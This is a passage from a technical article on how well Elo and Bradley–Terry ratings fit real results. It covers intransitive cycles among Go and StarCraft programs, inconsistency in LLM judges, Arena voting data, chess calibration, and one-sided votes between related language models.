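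Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength R and a consistency c. For transitive games, on the 400-point scale, their formula becomes:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−c_A × c_B × (R_A − R_B)/400))

A player with high consistency more reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. In the card game above, strengths of 191, 95 and 0 for A, B and C, with a consistency of 2 for B and 1 for the others, give the stronger player in each pair exactly a 75% chance of winning. But this formula can fit any transitive results among three players, so a real test of it needs a larger pool.

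They applied the method to 4.7 million chess games from the site Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every consistency score was positive, which in their model means the results are transitive. The StarCraft results looked less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. But the chess players were all rated above 2200, and the method judged transitivity only from the largest component of the results, so it would miss smaller departures from transitivity.

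The evidence against additivity is less direct. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in tables of win rates, many of them between game-playing programs, and predicted the hidden entries from the rest. Their method beat Elo on average, but its advantage was largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide forces between battlefields. Those games aren't transitive, so the result doesn't show that transitive games aren't additive.

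### Testing the model on eight datasets

Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley–Terry model directly in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* They used a likelihood-ratio test, which asks whether adding extra terms to a model improves its fit by more than chance would:

1. Split the matches at random into two halves and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the first half.
2. Fit the model again from scratch to the second half and record the total log loss.
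3. Repeat the second fit with extra terms calculated from the first half. For most datasets, these were the two players' first-half ratings.
4. Double the reduction in total log loss and compare it with the values expected by chance if the Bradley–Terry model is true. This gives the p-value, the probability of a reduction at least that large.

The test didn't reject the model for Arena or the card game Hearthstone when the extra terms were first-half ratings. Tang and colleagues then switched to terms based on Bertrand and colleagues' two-number method, and the test rejected the model for both. Running a second test when the first doesn't reject the model makes a false rejection more likely, but doubling Arena's p-value to allow for this still gives only 0.002.

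They rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all eight datasets. The last column below shows the reduction in log loss per match tested. The Arena figure is calculated back from its p-value.

| Dataset | Players | Matches | p-value | Reduction in log loss per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 426,105 | 12.9 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.015 |
| Chess | 184,920 | 11.6 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0018 |
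| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1.5 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 190,230 | below 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 |
| Renju (a form of five-in-a-row) | 5,013 | 124,948 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0012 |
| Arena | 129 models | 1.5 million | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Hearthstone | 27 deck types | 62,453 | below 10⁻⁴ | 0.0008 |

The six results that rely on first-half ratings are less solid than their p-values suggest. The second fit can already reproduce any multiple of the difference between two first-half ratings, so the extra terms add only the sum of the two ratings. Tang and colleagues had also swapped the order of the two players at random, to remove any advantage from moving first. With the order random, the sum can't help predict which player wins, so a test using these terms shouldn't reject even a badly wrong model. It didn't reject the model for Blotto, where the model clearly doesn't hold. The large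 reductions elsewhere may have arisen because the computer hadn't finished fitting thousands of ratings, and the extra terms brought it closer to the best fit.

The Arena and Hearthstone results don't have this problem, because the terms based on the two-number method can represent patterns that ratings cannot.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, found more evidence against the rating model on Arena. They repeatedly split the votes at random, fitted ratings to one half and measured how far the other half departed from the predictions. They compared this distance with a threshold that data simulated from the rating model would exceed 5% of the time. About 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold with a small group of the AI models that appeared most often, and about 60% did with 21 AI models. Elo's original bell curve also fitted poorly with 21.

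Some of this misfit may have nothing to do with the models' strengths. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer came first, but the basic Bradley–Terry model ignores position. If voters favour one side, that preference shows up in the test as a departure from the model. Larger groups also contain more votes and more pairs, which makes an existing departure easier to detect.

Additivity also fails in basketball. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, tested it on nine NBA seasons between 2015–16 and 2024–25. Their test is for results on a continuous scale, so it checks whether average results between teams, rather than log-odds, add up. They rejected additivity in every season, with p-values below 0.0002 in eight and 0.045 in 2023–24. They note that researchers rarely check this assumption.

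### Why a certain rejection can mean a small error

A p-value measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how large the error is. Suppose the ratings predict 64% for a favourite who really wins 65% of the time. This error of one percentage point adds about 0.0002 to the log loss per match. Over 1,000 matches, it would raise the test statistic, which is twice the total reduction in log loss, by only about 0.4, too little to distinguish from chance. Over a million matches, the same error would raise the statistic by about 435, and the test would reject the model with near certainty.

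The card game's average error adds about 0.013 to the loss per match, roughly 60 times as much. Arena's reduction of 0.00001 is far smaller than either, and for evenly matched models it corresponds to an error of about a quarter of a percentage point. But the test only measures the part of the error that its extra terms capture, so the full error could be larger.

A test that fails to reject an assumption doesn't show that the assumption is true. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes this point about the usual tests of transitivity, which assume that it holds and, with few matches, rarely find evidence against it. Toyoda's test assumes that transitivity doesn't hold, so rejecting that assumption is evidence that it does. However, the test needs the same number of matches between every pair of players, and Toyoda's simulations used at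 least 100 per pair. Most rating pools fall far short of this, because most pairs of players have never met.

### Strength that changes over time

A batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model also makes two assumptions about time:

- Strength is fixed, so p_AB is the same whenever A and B play.
- Old results still count, so a match from two years ago says as much about the next one as yesterday's match does.

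Both assumptions fail if a player improves. Old results can become less useful even when no player changes, for example if voters start asking language models harder questions. Online updating is one remedy. Fang and colleagues describe another, which replaces each player's fixed strength with a function of time.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* includes a second test better suited to finding such changes. It adds the players' online Elo ratings just before each match as extra terms, which can help if recent results contain information that fixed strengths miss. With updates equivalent to K = 14, this test rejected the fixed-strength model for all eight datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. With K of about 1.7, it didn't reject the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12), perhaps because the ratings then change too slowly to reflect a player's current form.

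The Hearthstone result, however, is implausibly good. The reported improvement would cut the log loss from at most 0.693 to below 0.14, which would make a card game almost perfectly predictable. The order of the matches in the data probably caused this, because the matches came from a table of results between deck types.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled the chess matches into 100 random orders and calculated Elo ratings for each. The ratings from the real order stood out from the shuffled ones, with a p-value of 0.01, about the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. So something about the matches changed over time, but it could be who played whom, how strong the players were, or both. Their evidence that skill changes is mostly a general observation that head-to-head results, in tennis for example, can change dramatically over the years.

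Recent ratings also improved the fit for Arena, by less than 0.001 in log loss per vote. Most of Arena's models don't change, so shifts in voters, prompts or opponents are a more likely explanation than shifts in strength.

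## Do AI systems beat one another in cycles?

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half of its matches, so a batch fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. More data doesn't lower the log loss, which stays at 0.693, while predicting the true win rates would give 0.500.

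If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, the results violate even weak transitivity, and no ranking of the three players fits them all. Such cycles occur among game-playing programs. Language models that judge other models' answers sometimes produce cycles among answers to a single question, but human votes on Arena show almost no sign of them.

### The part that one rating can't express

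Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split a table of win rates into a transitive part, which one rating per player can express, and a cyclic part, which it can't. On the 400-point scale, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each pair's win rate into log-odds in rating points, which is the rating gap that would predict it. An 80% win rate becomes +241 for the winner and −241 for the loser.
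2. Average each player's log-odds over the whole pool, counting zero for the player against itself. This average is the player's rating.
3. Subtract the rating gap from each pair's log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

In the example above, every player's average is (241 − 241 + 0)/3 = 0, so the whole table is cyclic. Most tables are a mixture. If C beats A only 60% of the time, A's rating is 57, B's is 0 and C's is −57:

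| Match | Win rate | Log-odds in points | Rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | +241 | +57 | +184 |
| B against C | 80% | +241 | +57 | +184 |
| C against A | 60% | +70 | −114 | +184 |

One rating per player reproduces every win rate only if the cyclic part is zero for every pair, which is the additive condition again. The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle, so its name is a little misleading. In the card game where the better player always wins 75% of the time, the players have a clear order, yet each pair has a cyclic part of 64 points. We have to check the win rates themselves to find out whether a cycle exists.

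A batch fit doesn't recover these ratings exactly. For the table above, it puts A 47 points ahead of B instead of 57. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that the fit works on win probabilities, but the two parts separate cleanly only in log-odds. Cycles can therefore distort the ratings as well as the predictions.

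### Adding a position to each rating

Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, or mElo, keeps the rating R and gives each player extra numbers to represent the cyclic part. In the simplest version there are two, u and v, which we can think of as a position on a map. On the 400-point scale, the prediction is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B)/400))

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of everything inside the inner brackets, so the two players' expected scores still add up to 100%. The new term is zero if both players lie in the same direction from the centre of the map, and largest if their directions are at right angles.

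For the three players who each beat the next 80% of the time, all the ratings are zero and the positions are evenly spaced around a circle:

| Player | R | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −8.3 | 14.4 |
| C | 0 | −8.3 | −14.4 |

For A against B, the new term is 16.7 × 14.4 − 0 × (−8.3), or about 241 points, which gives A an expected score of 80%. The same calculation gives B 80% against C, and C 80% against A.

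Larger pools can contain several overlapping cycles, so mElo can give each player more pairs of numbers. The disc decomposition from Bertrand and colleagues drops R and uses only the pairs. They proved that a single pair per player can represent only a table that is entirely transitive or one with a cycle running through every player. Their strength-and-consistency formula is the transitive case. They also fit the numbers directly to the win rates, which avoids infinite log-odds for players who always win.

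*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* calls both methods Elo2k, although the version it tests has no separate rating. Whether the extra numbers improve predictions depends largely on how many matches each player has.

### Game-playing programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo on seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that used a policy network, which suggests moves.

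| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo made the wrong program the favourite in two of the three matches, while mElo got all three right. But eight programs have only 28 win rates between them, and mElo fitted these using three numbers per program, or 24 in total, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The table is therefore good evidence of a cycle but weak evidence that mElo would predict new matches better than Elo.

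*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are generally most common among strategies of middling skill. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the number of cycles at that skill. The bottom is narrow because the worst strategies lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because many different styles work about equally well and counter one another. Among the strongest strategies, few weaknesses remain for a particular style to exploit, so skill mostly decides the result.

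Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist in many games. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair. If the early moves allow enough different signals, any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including a cycle. In noughts and crosses, any pattern is possible among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But such strategies sometimes lose on purpose, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that people are unlikely to play them. We can therefore infer little from the proof about how often programs that are trying to win form cycles.

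They examined tables of results from nine games and found the spinning-top shape in each. One of the best-known tables covers 888 agents saved during the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reanalysed it and found more cyclic interactions among agents from the middle of training, broadly as the hypothesis predicts.

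The AlphaStar agents still have a strong overall order. Bertrand and colleagues found that the largest component of the agents' results was transitive. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* generated matches from the same table, and with almost 18,000 matches per agent, Elo2k predicted these matches better than Elo. The gain may come partly from cycles and partly from transitive results that aren't additive, since Elo2k can represent both.

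Human chess has a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that the number of cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year examined. This may help explain why Bertrand and colleagues found chess transitive among players rated above 2200.

### A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak one

A Go program can be far stronger than any human and still belong to a cycle, although the spinning top suggests that cycles should matter little among the strongest players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, even though it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

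The attacking program won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

No set of single ratings can come close to fitting these results. A 97% win rate puts the trained opponent about 600 points above KataGo. If KataGo beats a particular amateur 99.9% of the time, it is about 1,200 points above the amateur. The trained opponent would then be about 1,800 points above the amateur and should lose about three games in 100,000 to them, but it usually loses. In Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top scheme, a player in a higher layer beats everyone in the layers below, so KataGo, the amateur and the trained opponent would all have to share a layer because they beat one another in a cycle.

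KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each:

| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

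The defences helped against the attacks already known, but none stopped a newly trained opponent. KataGo's rating may still predict its results well against ordinary players, who aren't trained to exploit it. But games against ordinary players provide little evidence of how KataGo would do against someone looking for a weakness, so its rating is a poor guide to those results.

### Language models as judges

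Many tests of language models replace human voters with another language model. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a judge model to compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline. A judge model can produce a cycle on a single instruction if it ranks A's answer above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. This inconsistency in the judge doesn't by itself show that the three models beat one another in a cycle overall.

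In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using two OpenAI models as judges. They had the judges make every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Each row below covers one set of three models and shows the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
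|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between neighbours | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best two close | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Weakest two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Choosing at random between the answers in each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. It mostly responded to the order of the answers. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent but still produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but increased the number of cycles.

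These inconsistencies largely averaged out. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and found no cycle in the overall win rates among the 1,140 possible sets of three. A few cycles appeared when they showed the judge each pair of answers in one random order instead of both orders.

However, a single rating per model didn't quite fit the overall win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o would therefore have equal ratings, and GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

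Rankings also depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models always kept the same rank. They attribute this to non-transitive preferences, although near-ties between models would also change ranks. Comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to Arena's. With a correction for answer length, the number of model pairs ordered differently from Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

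Later work measures a judge's consistency with an older statistic, the coefficient of consistency. It is based on circular triads, which are sets of three items that the judge prefers in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The coefficient is 1 minus the fraction of the largest possible number of circular triads that the judge produces, so a judge with none scores 1. In a long list, at most about a quarter of all sets of three can be circular, so a judge who makes 5% of them circular scores about 0.8.

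*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the coefficient to models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, which judged who should come first for housing support or emergency care. Llama always had the best coefficient, but Qwen's rankings changed least across repeats of the whole process. A judge can have few circular triads and still give a different order each time, for example if it makes a new random list for each repeat and follows that list consistently. The coefficient also can't detect consistent bias in a judge.

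### Human votes on Arena

If Arena's models beat one another in substantial cycles, a method that can represent cycles should predict new votes better than the Bradley–Terry model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million votes on 129 models and a later set of 135,634 votes on 53 models. One of the alternatives they tried, a model with four extra numbers for each language model, can represent cycles.

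They fitted each method to part of the data and scored it on the rest. They held out random votes or the latest votes in some tests, and every vote between certain pairs in others. The flexible methods, including the one for cycles, reduced the log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote overall, which is about how much a one-percentage-point error in the predicted win probability adds in a close match. These methods did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs that were missing from the data used to fit them.

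*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* supports the same conclusion. When the methods predicted each Arena vote from earlier ones, Elo had a log loss of 0.6607 and Elo2k 0.6611. The two methods were also very close when fitted to all the votes in hindsight, so Elo2k's extra numbers added little even when they didn't have to be learned vote by vote.

Bakshi and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry model mispredicts votes between related models. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. The difference widens the favourite's lead but leaves the same model ahead, so it creates no cycles.

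These results suggest that cycles cause little of the error in Arena's predictions. There could still be cycles among a few models or on a particular kind of prompt, which an average over more than a million votes could easily hide.

### Rankings designed for cycles

Instead of predicting matches in a cycle, some methods try to rank the players fairly in spite of it. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which works as follows:

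1. Find a mix of players that no player beats on average, measured in log-odds. If several mixes qualify, take the most even one.
2. Score each player by its average log-odds against that mix.

For the three players in the opening example, the mix is a third of each, and all three score zero. If one player tends to beat everyone else, the mix is that player alone, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it.

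Adding copies of a system can distort Elo ratings but doesn't affect Nash averaging. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the opening example. With equal numbers of matches between all pairs, B now has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. A batch fit puts B 106 points above A and predicts that B will win 65% of their matches, although B actually wins 20%. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mix between the two copies, and all four systems score zero.

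However, its scores can jump after a tiny change in the results. In an example based on one in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half of its matches against A, the three players form a cycle and all score zero. If A wins slightly more than half, the mix contains only A. A and C then score about zero, but B drops to −261 points, although none of its results have changed. With few matches between A and C, chance could decide which ranking appears.

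Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps and other drawbacks. The method is only as good as the selection of players, and users can't choose which opponents matter most. Computing an equilibrium is also impractical for large games with more than two players, so other researchers developed alternatives such as α-Rank.

Voting theory has dealt with cycles since the 18th century, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can form them even if every voter is consistent. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then each candidate beats the next by two votes to one. Several voting rules can rank AI systems if we treat each pair's matches as an election:

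- Borda's rule adds up each player's points. If all pairs play equally often, it gives the same order as a batch fit, so it doesn't solve the problem.
- Copeland's rule counts how many opponents each player beats more often than not. It ignores the margin, so winning 51% of matches counts as much as winning 99%.
- Ranked pairs accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any result that would complete a cycle.

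In the Go example, Copeland's rule gives the two AlphaGo versions and Zen one victory each, so they tie. Ranked pairs accepts the policy version's 100% record against Zen, then the value version's 70% against the policy version. It skips Zen's 60% against the value version because accepting it would complete the cycle. The value version ranks first, the policy version second and Zen last, even though Zen usually beats the value version. Both rules also need results for every pair, which most rating pools lack.

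The main objection to these rankings is that they don't predict match results. Bertrand and colleagues separate methods that forecast matches from those that "only" rank players, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* leaves most ranking methods out of its comparison partly for this reason. Using Nash averages as ratings can produce badly wrong predictions. In the example where B drops to −261, the gap between B and C would give C an expected score of 82% against B, but B wins 82% of their matches.

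This matters less if the aim is to choose one system or to stop copies from changing the order. Elo's prediction of 50% for every match in the opening example is hardly useful either. mElo can predict those matches, but it can't determine which system should be first, because it gives all three the same rating.

When a pool is small and every pair has played many matches, a table of head-to-head win rates can be used to predict results and find any cycles. This would be hard for Arena's text list. If its 9.2 million votes were spread evenly over all 90,951 pairs, each pair would have about 102, enough to measure a win rate only to within about 10 percentage points.

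## How closely do predicted win rates match real ones?

Predicted win rates are often within a few percentage points of real ones, but the errors follow patterns. In chess, favourites have scored less than their ratings predict. On Arena, predictions for unrelated language models are about right on average, but between related models, such as an old and a new version, the favourite wins more often than predicted. Ties complicate the comparison because they make the average score differ from the win rate.

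### How to test calibration

A batch fit reproduces each player's total score in the matches it uses, so those matches can make its predictions look better than they are. A fair test needs matches that haven't yet influenced the ratings:

1. Set some matches aside and calculate the ratings from the rest.
2. Predict the favourite's expected score in each held-out match.
3. Group the matches by prediction, for example 50–55%, 55–60% and so on.
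4. Compare the average prediction in each group with the favourites' actual average score.

Which matches to hold out depends on what the ratings are for. Holding out random matches tests typical predictions, holding out the latest matches tests forecasts, and holding out every match between certain pairs tests predictions for players who have never faced each other.

Observed win rates are noisier in small groups of matches. If the true win rate is 76% and there are no ties, the observed rate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of it in a group of 400 matches, and within about 1 in a group of 10,000. Errors can also cancel inside a group. If the ratings overestimate favourites in half of the matches and underestimate them by the same amount in the other half, the group's overall win rate will still match the prediction. Sorting matches by type as well helps reveal such errors.

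The calibration slope is the factor by which we should multiply every predicted rating gap to best match the held-out results. Favourites do worse than predicted if the slope is below 1 and better if it is above 1. With a slope of 0.8, a predicted gap of 200 points should be 160 points, and the favourite scores 71.5% instead of 76.0%.

### Overrated favourites in chess

The statistician Jeff Sonas had access to almost all the games that FIDE used for its ratings between October 2007 and August 2010, 1.54 million in total. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, grouped them by rating gap and compared the results with FIDE's table of expected scores, which is close to the usual formula:

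| Rating gap | Games | Expected score of the favourite | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4,642 | 73% | about 70% |
| 240 | 3,180 | 80% | about 76% |
| 400 | 836 | 92% | 88.2% |

The curve had the right shape, but the rating gaps were too wide. Sonas found that shrinking every gap by a sixth made the predictions fit well, which is equivalent to a calibration slope of 0.83.

Mark Glickman's 1995 survey of chess ratings had reported a similar error. According to *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, players with a 200-point advantage scored about 72% in Glickman's data instead of the predicted 76%. Sonas's correction gives 72.3% for the same gap.

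FIDE's 400-point rule caused the opposite error in very uneven games. It treated any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeded 92%. But players with an advantage of 700 to 900 points scored 98% to 100%. With K = 10, a player who scores 99% in ten such games gains 7 points for a normal result. Sonas saw no good reason to keep the rule and suggested that any cap should be closer to 800 points.

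The rule may also have contributed to the error at smaller rating gaps. A reader of Sonas's article argued that strong players became overrated by collecting these extra points, and then scored below expectation against opponents closer to their own level. Testing this would require ratings calculated without a cap, and all of Sonas's came from a system with one.

The problem later grew worse among weaker players. In March 2024, FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000, following a proposal by Sonas. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the adjustment for players rated between 1000 and 2000:

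new rating = 0.6 × old rating + 0.4 × 2000

A player rated 1500 moved to 1700, and one rated 1700 moved to 1820. The gap between them shrank from 200 points to 120, so the favourite's expected score fell from 76% to 67%. The change was meant to make results match FIDE's table again.

This correction is much stronger than the one Sonas proposed in 2011. Milvang blames deflation, a general fall in ratings relative to playing strength, and says it increased month by month. To adjust older games, Milvang multiplied gaps between ratings below 2000 by about 0.67 for January 2016 and 0.57 for April 2023. A single adjustment removes the error that has built up, but the gaps can stretch again if whatever caused the deflation continues. Milvang's games all predate the change, so they can't show whether the new ratings stayed calibrated.

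### How rating errors flatten the results

Favourites can score less than predicted even if the formula is right, because the ratings contain errors. Suppose the estimated gap is 200 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 0 or 400. The favourite's expected score is 50% in the first case and 90.9% in the second, so the average is 70.5%, below the 76.0% predicted for a 200-point gap. The errors don't cancel because the expected score rises more slowly as the gap grows. Widening the gap from 200 to 400 points adds 15 percentage points to the favourite's expected score, while narrowing it from 200 to 0 subtracts 26.

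For a more realistic calculation, let the true gap vary around 200 according to a bell curve and average the expected score over it:

| Standard deviation of the error in the gap | Average score of the favourite |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 76.0% |
| 78 points | 75.1% |
| 141 points | 73.3% |
| 200 points | 71.4% |

The 78-point row matches the noise that online updates with K = 32 produce between two equal players. The 141-point row corresponds to independent errors with a standard deviation of 100 points in each player's rating. Getting down to Glickman's 72% would take about 180 points of error in the rating gap, or almost 130 per player. Errors that large are plausible for newcomers but high for established players.

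Smaller errors are enough if we don't assume that the true gap is 200 on average. Highly rated players have often been lucky as well as good, so a large estimated gap tends to overstate the true one. If true gaps and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the errors have a fifth of the variance of the true gaps, the true gap is on average five-sixths of the estimated gap, which is the factor Sonas found. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 300 points, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 134 points to produce this factor. The flattening in the table would lower the favourite's score further.

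Putting estimated rating gaps into a curve meant for true gaps makes predictions overconfident. *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* goes too far in arguing that every simple prediction curve must have this problem, because a flatter curve fitted to the estimated gaps can be right on average, as Sonas's correction was. But one curve can't suit both a match between newcomers and a match between veterans, so Glicko shrinks the gap more when the ratings are less certain.

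Predicted win rates can also be too close to 50% when ratings are wrong. When newcomers all start with the same rating, the rating gaps between them are too small at first, and the stronger ones win more often than predicted until their ratings catch up.

### Votes between related language models

Arena's ratings use so many votes that estimation error is a minor problem. Bakshi and colleagues found a different error in its predictions, which depends on how closely two models are related. They sorted pairs of models into four groups, using only public information about the models:

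- versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4
- different sizes from one generation, such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B
- other models from the same lab
- unrelated models

They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a multiplier, k, for each group:

log-odds of A beating B = k × (A's strength − B's strength)

The multiplier k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models, and its other values are estimated together with the strengths. If k is above 1 for related models, votes between them are more one-sided than the same strength gap would produce between unrelated models.

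Their main dataset has 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They dropped ties, and then pairs of models with fewer than 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes. They repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from April to July 2025, with a minimum of 30 votes per pair.

| Relationship | Pairs in the main data | Multiplier, main data (95% interval) | A 60% prediction becomes | Multiplier, 2025 data |
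|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 63.5% | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 62.5% | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 61.2% | 1.17 |

The Llama 3 pair had an observed win rate of 64.7%, compared with the 60.3% implied by the ratings. These win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 rating points. The observed rate is well measured because it comes from 7,797 votes, excluding ties. The difference was larger for yi-large-preview, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, which had a predicted 55% chance against its sibling yi-large but won 65% of 229 votes. This pair is unusual, since the average multiplier for versions would only raise the prediction from 55% to 57%. Its observed win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

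Bakshi and colleagues also checked the pattern without fitting k. For each pair, they compared the direct results with those implied by the two models' votes against shared opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the direct and implied log-odds should be equal on average. Their ratio was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from the same lab. The close match for unrelated models is reassuring for Arena, because about 89% of its votes in the main dataset were between unrelated models.

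The 2025 evidence is weaker. Together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but when only pairs with at least 50 votes are counted, none is clearly above 1 on its own. With that minimum, the 95% interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. These results are compatible with the earlier multipliers, but also with a much smaller effect.

The multipliers also make the errors in ordinary ratings look larger than they are. When Bakshi and colleagues held out a random fifth of the main dataset, the calibration slope for related models was 1.09, which means a predicted win rate of 60% corresponds to a real one of about 61%. The slope is lower than most of the multipliers partly because ordinary ratings already reflect some votes between related models. A harder test used ratings fitted only to votes between unrelated models to predict win rates between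 related ones. These predictions were typically off by 2 to 3 percentage points.

### Why near-copies are easier to tell apart

Bakshi and colleagues draw their explanation from the theory of choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener may hesitate between music and something quite different, but will pick the better recording fairly reliably.

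Elo's original bell-curve model, with its standard deviation of 200 points for each player's performance, shows how this could work. If two language models are good and bad on the same prompts, much of the variation in the difference between them cancels. With a correlation of ρ between their performances, the standard deviation of the difference becomes:

200 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If two models' performances have a correlation of 0.47, the standard deviation of the difference between them falls from 283 to 206 points, which has the same effect as multiplying the rating gap by 1.37. With a 200-point gap, the stronger model then wins 83% of the time instead of 76%. Shared variation therefore makes results more one-sided, while errors in the ratings make them look more even.

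Votes were more one-sided when the two models used more similar wording. In the 2025 data, each standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by about 12%, and knowing which models were related added little once the analysis accounted for wording. In a smaller set of 2024 votes that included the answers, formatting predicted the effect best, but family relationships still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets. This doesn't prove that similar wording causes the effect, because models from one family write alike for many reasons.

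More direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several models' answers to the same prompt. Two versions of the same model tended to do well or badly together. After allowing for each model's average rating, their ratings had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, although the data contain only two pairs of versions.

Bakshi and colleagues also had four language models act as judges, making 138,400 choices among two or three answers. If near-copies share their strengths, adding a near-copy of A to a choice between A and B should take votes mainly from A. Adding one did shift votes away from A, raising the log-odds of B over A by 0.10 compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength. Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, and its 95% interval included zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from combining prompts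 on which A and its near-copy both do well with prompts on which both do badly. Differences among voters could have a similar effect on Arena.

### Does the effect survive other choices?

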